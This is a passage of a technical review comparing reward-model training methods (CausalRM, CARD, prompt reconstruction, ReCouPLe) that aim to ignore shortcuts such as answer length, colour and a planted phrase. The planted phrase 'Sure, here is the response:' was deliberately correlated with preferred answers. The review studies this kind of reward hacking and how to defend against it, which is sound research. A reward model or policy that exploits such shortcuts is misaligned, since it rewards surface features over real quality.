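| Ordinary | 67.9% / 83.0% | 70.6% / 59.7% | 67.8% / 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% / 82.2% | 71.1% / 60.7% | 72.5% / 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% / 82.5% | 70.8% / 59.8% | 48.0% / 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% / 85.6% | 72.3% / 62.3% | 74.0% / 89.6% |

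Before PPO, the mathematics policy scored 66.9% and 80.0%. InfoRM's policy did so badly partly because it often stopped putting its final answer in the required box, so the grader had no answer to score. In dialogue, the language model Qwen3-Max compared the policies' answers. On data from the training source, it preferred CausalRM's policy to the ordinary model's in 54.8% of comparisons and the reverse in 12.1%; the rest were ties. On data from other sources, CausalRM's policy won 31.6% of comparisons with GoalRM's and lost 17.8%. The extra parts increased the mathematics reward model's training time only slightly, from 6.2 hours to 6.5.

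### Do the scores ignore length and a planted phrase?

To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped the chosen solutions to mathematics problems by length and averaged the normalised reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD reward model and 0.12 for ODIN, although the latter two explicitly target length. The ordinary model and the other baselines gave longer solutions noticeably lower scores.

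However, a flat curve on chosen solutions is weak evidence of invariance, because the test never changes a solution's length while keeping the rest the same. All these solutions are correct, so a model that recognised correctness well would give them similar scores however it treated length. Longer solutions also tend to belong to harder problems, where a weaker model may be less sure that the solution is correct.

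Another experiment did edit the solutions, but it changed a relevant feature by replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. CausalRM is evidently better at detecting wrong final answers, which might also partly explain its flat length curve.

The sycophancy test is more informative, although it also concerns a stock phrase, like Wang and colleagues' experiment. The researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF. In the test data, they added it to chosen and rejected answers alike with a probability of 30%. On test data from the same source, the ordinary model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on unaltered data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. Assuming the phrase was added to each answer independently,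 CausalRM would have lost about nine points if the phrase had decided every test pair in which only one answer contained it.

The objective doesn't explain this success. A scorer given only the phrase could reduce the Bradley-Terry loss on the altered training data from 0.69 to 0.37, while recording the phrase in $z^c$ would add less than 0.005 to the objective. Minimising the objective should therefore produce a model that rewards the phrase.

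The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part at a time, don't settle the matter. The table gives preference accuracy.

| Version | Mathematics (same / other) | Planted phrase (same / other) |
|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1% / 85.6% | 70.6% / 61.2% |
| No reconstruction | 68.5% / 83.1% | 70.2% / 58.6% |
| No adversary | 67.0% / 81.5% | 67.3% / 57.2% |
| No bottleneck on $z^c$ | 67.3% / 81.1% | 70.1% / 57.1% |
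| No KL term on $z^{nc}$ | 64.0% / 81.6% | 63.9% / 59.0% |
| Neither KL term | 60.4% / 74.6% | 46.0% / 48.0% |
| One vector (as in InfoRM) | 66.1% / 82.5% | 66.8% / 57.3% |

Removing the reconstruction term made the results in the last column slightly worse. It should have improved them if reconstruction pushed the phrase into $z^c$, so this effect doesn't seem to matter much in practice. The bottleneck on $z^c$ is the only term that directly acts to keep the phrase out, but removing it lowers accuracy on the same source by just half a point. With both KL terms removed, the model does worse than guessing, which suggests that training broke down.

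Removing the adversary lowers accuracy on the planted-phrase test by three to four points and raises the spread across length bins from 0.03 to 0.13. Yang and colleagues explain that the adversary stops information about the reward from leaking into $z^{nc}$. But the reward layer doesn't take $z^{nc}$ as input, so a leak there can't make the score depend on length. The adversary can affect the score only by changing the language model that produces $h$. Perhaps the reversed gradient makes the language model rely less on whatever predicts the labels most easily, but the experiments don't test this.

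### Recovering the relevant features with a surrogate

Yang and colleagues also prove that a model can recover the causal factors up to a reversible transformation. Their theorem assumes that the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and that the learned vector has the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's objective doesn't use environments, so the theorem doesn't show that training with this objective finds the right split.

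The first theorem by Ng and colleagues covers data that include a *surrogate* $S$, such as length, for the spurious factor. They assume that hidden features $Z$ determine the text and can be recovered from it. $Z_C$ contains the features that are independent of the surrogate, and $Z_S$ contains the rest. The aim is to learn a vector $\hat Z_C$ that carries exactly the same information as $Z_C$.

Their main assumption concerns any set $A$ of feature values whose definition involves $Z_S$. The probability of $A$ must differ between at least two values of the surrogate:

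$$P(Z \in A \mid S = s_1) \neq P(Z \in A \mid S = s_2)$$

The proof is by contradiction. Training makes $\hat Z_C$ independent of $S$, so the probability that $\hat Z_C$ falls in a given region is the same for every value of $S$. If $\hat Z_C$ depended on $Z_S$, some region would correspond to a set $A$ whose definition involves $Z_S$, and by the assumption, the probability of $A$ would change with $S$.

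The assumption is much stronger than it looks. The earlier scorer gives 1 to bold programming answers and plain history answers, and half of all answers are about each topic. The set of answers that score 1 depends on bold text, but it contains half of the bold answers and half of the plain ones, which violates the assumption. Such a set exists whenever $Z_C$ and $Z_S$ are independent at each value of $S$ and some property of $Z_C$ divides the answers in half. Continuous features always have such a property. The theorem therefore excludes by assumption the scorers that match distributions without being invariant, and doesn't show that training avoids them.

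### CARD's separate first stage

CARD, the method that Ng and colleagues built on this theorem, has two stages. The first trains a *variational autoencoder*, which compresses each text into a vector and reconstructs the text from it, to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(T \mid \hat Z)\big] + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(\hat Z \mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z \mid S)\big) + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(\hat Z_C, S)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the text $T$. The KL term keeps the learned features close to a distribution in which only the spurious ones depend directly on the surrogate. The HSIC term uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure of dependence, to push $\hat Z_C$ towards independence from $S$. The second stage trains a small reward model on $\hat Z_C$ with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

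The first stage doesn't use the preference labels, so they can't cause $\hat Z_C$ to encode a shortcut. In CausalRM and the MMD reward model, by contrast, the preference loss works against the separation throughout training.

In a simulation with known features and a two-valued surrogate, Ng and colleagues predicted the true $Z_C$ from the learned vector and vice versa. The predictions explained 83% of the variance on average, so the recovery was good but incomplete. On the planted-phrase data described earlier, CARD's accuracy stayed within five points of the accuracy of a model trained without the phrase, no matter how far the test correlation had shifted. The plain model's accuracy differed from that model's by more than 15 points in some cases.

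An ablation on the shoe reviews, where colour and size were the shortcuts, helps show where the benefit comes from. It compares reward models trained on different parts of the autoencoder's output. The last column shows Bias@C, which measures how much a concept influences the verdict, averaged over all test correlations.

| Input to the reward model | Worst-case accuracy | Average Bias@C |
|---|---|---|
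| $\hat Z_C$ only | 60% | 0.15 |
| $\hat Z_S$ only | 53% | 0.40 |
| Both | 55% | 0.42 |

Dropping $\hat Z_S$ greatly reduces the bias, as intended, but raises the worst-case accuracy by only five points, to 60%. The plain reward model scored 31%, so most of the improvement comes from passing the text through the autoencoder, even with the supposedly spurious half included. An accuracy of 60% is also low for telling positive reviews from negative ones, so the autoencoder probably loses much of the relevant information too.

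### Recovering them from differences between labellers

Without a surrogate, Ng and colleagues rely on labellers who respond to different features. If one labeller's reward depends on features 1 to 4 and another's on features 3 to 5, they share features 3 and 4. Ng and colleagues' second theorem shows when a model can recover the shared features. Under the earlier assumptions about labellers, these are exactly the legitimate features.

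The proof first shows that the labellers' linear rewards determine the features up to a linear transformation. A limit on how many features each labeller's reward may use then separates the shared features from the others. The proof needs at least as many labellers with linearly independent weights as there are features, so a model with 100 hidden features would need at least 100 such labellers. The theorem also treats each labeller's reward as an observed number, whereas preference data contain only choices. CARD and all the experiments use a surrogate, so this second theorem remains untested.

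### Reconstructing the prompt's intent

The prompt can provide the missing signal. As described earlier, Lu and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the answer and add $k$ times the difference in error to the score gap. Before the decoder reads the answer's representation, a *sparse autoencoder* re-expresses it as a long list of features, of which only the 192 strongest stay active. Without this step, the share of cases in which an original answer had a lower error than its padded or flattering rewrite fell from 87.7% to 74.7%. Using several answers to each prompt helped more than using more prompts. With one answer per prompt, the share was 79.3% for 20,000 prompts and 83.3% for 80,000.

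These results don't fit well with the theory that the decoder's output hardly depends on style. If it didn't depend on style at all, an answer and its restyled version would have the same error. The actual differences can be small, as in an example about tacos where the error rises from 0.7713 to 0.7767 when the answer becomes more effusive. But $k$ is 64,000 for the larger reward model, so this difference of 0.0054 becomes 346 points inside the Bradley-Terry loss, where a gap of 3 already means 95% confidence.

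Because $k$ is so large, even tiny differences in error strongly affect how much a pair contributes to training. If the chosen answer's error is higher by 0.0001, the added 6.4 points almost eliminate the pair's update, but if it is lower by the same amount, the pair keeps nearly its full update until the reward model has built up a gap of several points. The method therefore mostly selects pairs in which the preferred answer also reflects the prompt better. It turns the term off when the chosen answer's error is higher by more than 0.005, which affects about 7% of pairs.

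Lu and colleagues compared their method with RRM on RewardBench, using Gemma-2 models and 70,000 training pairs. They adapted RRM to a model that scores one answer at a time, and for ties they penalized the squared gap between the two scores. The overall RewardBench score weights each section by its number of pairs.

| Model size | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
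| 9B | Ordinary | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| 9B | RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| 9B | Prompt reconstruction | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |
| 2B | Ordinary | 97.8 | 54.8 | 83.2 | 66.2 | 72.5 |
| 2B | RRM | 96.4 | 57.2 | 68.9 | 79.5 | 75.5 |
| 2B | Prompt reconstruction | 96.9 | 59.0 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 74.5 |

Prompt reconstruction scores less than a point higher than RRM with the larger model and a point lower with the smaller one. RRM's Safety scores fall by 9 and 14 points, a loss that did not appear in Liu and colleagues' results. One would expect this loss from a rule that ranks a harmful on-topic answer above an off-topic refusal. Prompt reconstruction lowers Safety less, but the smaller model's score dropped to 65.7 without an effective cut-off.

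In a test of length bias, GPT-4o-mini lengthened answers to helpfulness prompts and then shortened the lengthened versions, so both versions in each pair were rewrites, as in RATE. The ordinary 9B model gave the same length the higher score in about 75% of pairs, while the regularised model's split was 48 to 52. When one of two long versions drifted slightly off-topic, the regularised model scored the other higher 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model. In best-of-8 sampling, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the raw win rate didn't change.

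A fluent answer that addresses the prompt but gets the facts wrong can also have a low reconstruction error. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the preference labels for factual accuracy.

### Using stated reasons as directions

Labellers can also supply the signal themselves, as in the robot experiments by Hwang and colleagues that attached a reason to each preference. Their method is called ReCouPLe. A frozen language model converts the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the stated reason into a vector $\psi$. A trainable encoder converts the robot's trajectory $\tau$ (its sequence of states and actions) into a vector $\phi(\tau)$, and the reward is $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

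$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

The reward splits into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top\theta$. For example, let $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$. A preferred trajectory with $\phi = (2, 1)$ has $r_\parallel = 1.2$ and $r_\perp = 0.8$, and a rejected one with $\phi = (1, 1.5)$ has $r_\parallel = 0.6$ and $r_\perp = 1.2$.

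The Bradley-Terry loss applies to $r_\parallel$ alone, so in this example it is computed from a gap of 0.6. A strict version adds the squared difference in $r_\perp$ to the loss, here $0.4^2 = 0.16$, which pushes the two responses towards a tie on everything outside the stated reason. A looser version only encourages the gap in $r_\parallel$ to exceed the gap in $r_\perp$. Both versions also limit $r_\parallel$'s share of the reward so that $r_\perp$ doesn't vanish.

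The trajectory encoder has to learn what size looks like from the preferences, because the vector for "the cube is larger" doesn't by itself specify it. If the larger cube were red in every task, the encoder could just as well represent redness along that vector's direction. In the experiments, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, and all of them had the same reason attached, which marked their comparisons as having a common cause. Size is then the simplest feature that explains every preference along a single direction.

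The results with camera images fit this account. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on all four tasks after the researchers swapped the colours.

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

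When trained on only the picking and pushing tasks, the strict version was 70.7% accurate on picking. When the models received the simulator's state instead of images, the strict version's advantage was smaller, and on pulling it did slightly worse than the model without reasons. Removing the constraint on $r_\perp$ lowered average accuracy on two tasks after the swap from 87.2% to 72.6%. With 16 paraphrases of the reason, accuracy on picking rose from 82.0% to 86.7%.

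Another test used several different reasons per task and made the background colour the shortcut. After the backgrounds were swapped, a model trained without reasons on a single pushing task was right 23.3% of the time, while the looser version of ReCouPLe was right 79.3% of the time. The looser version also did better than the strict one, probably because the trajectories differed in legitimate ways that the stated reason didn't mention. Reasons also helped on a pick-and-place task that was absent from training, where accuracy rose from 54.7% to 66.3% with the strict version.

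All these tests used simulated robots. For chat answers, a labeller might give "more accurate" or "easier to follow" as a reason, and the same projection would apply. But if accurate answers were longer in every group of comparisons, the direction for "more accurate" could still include length.
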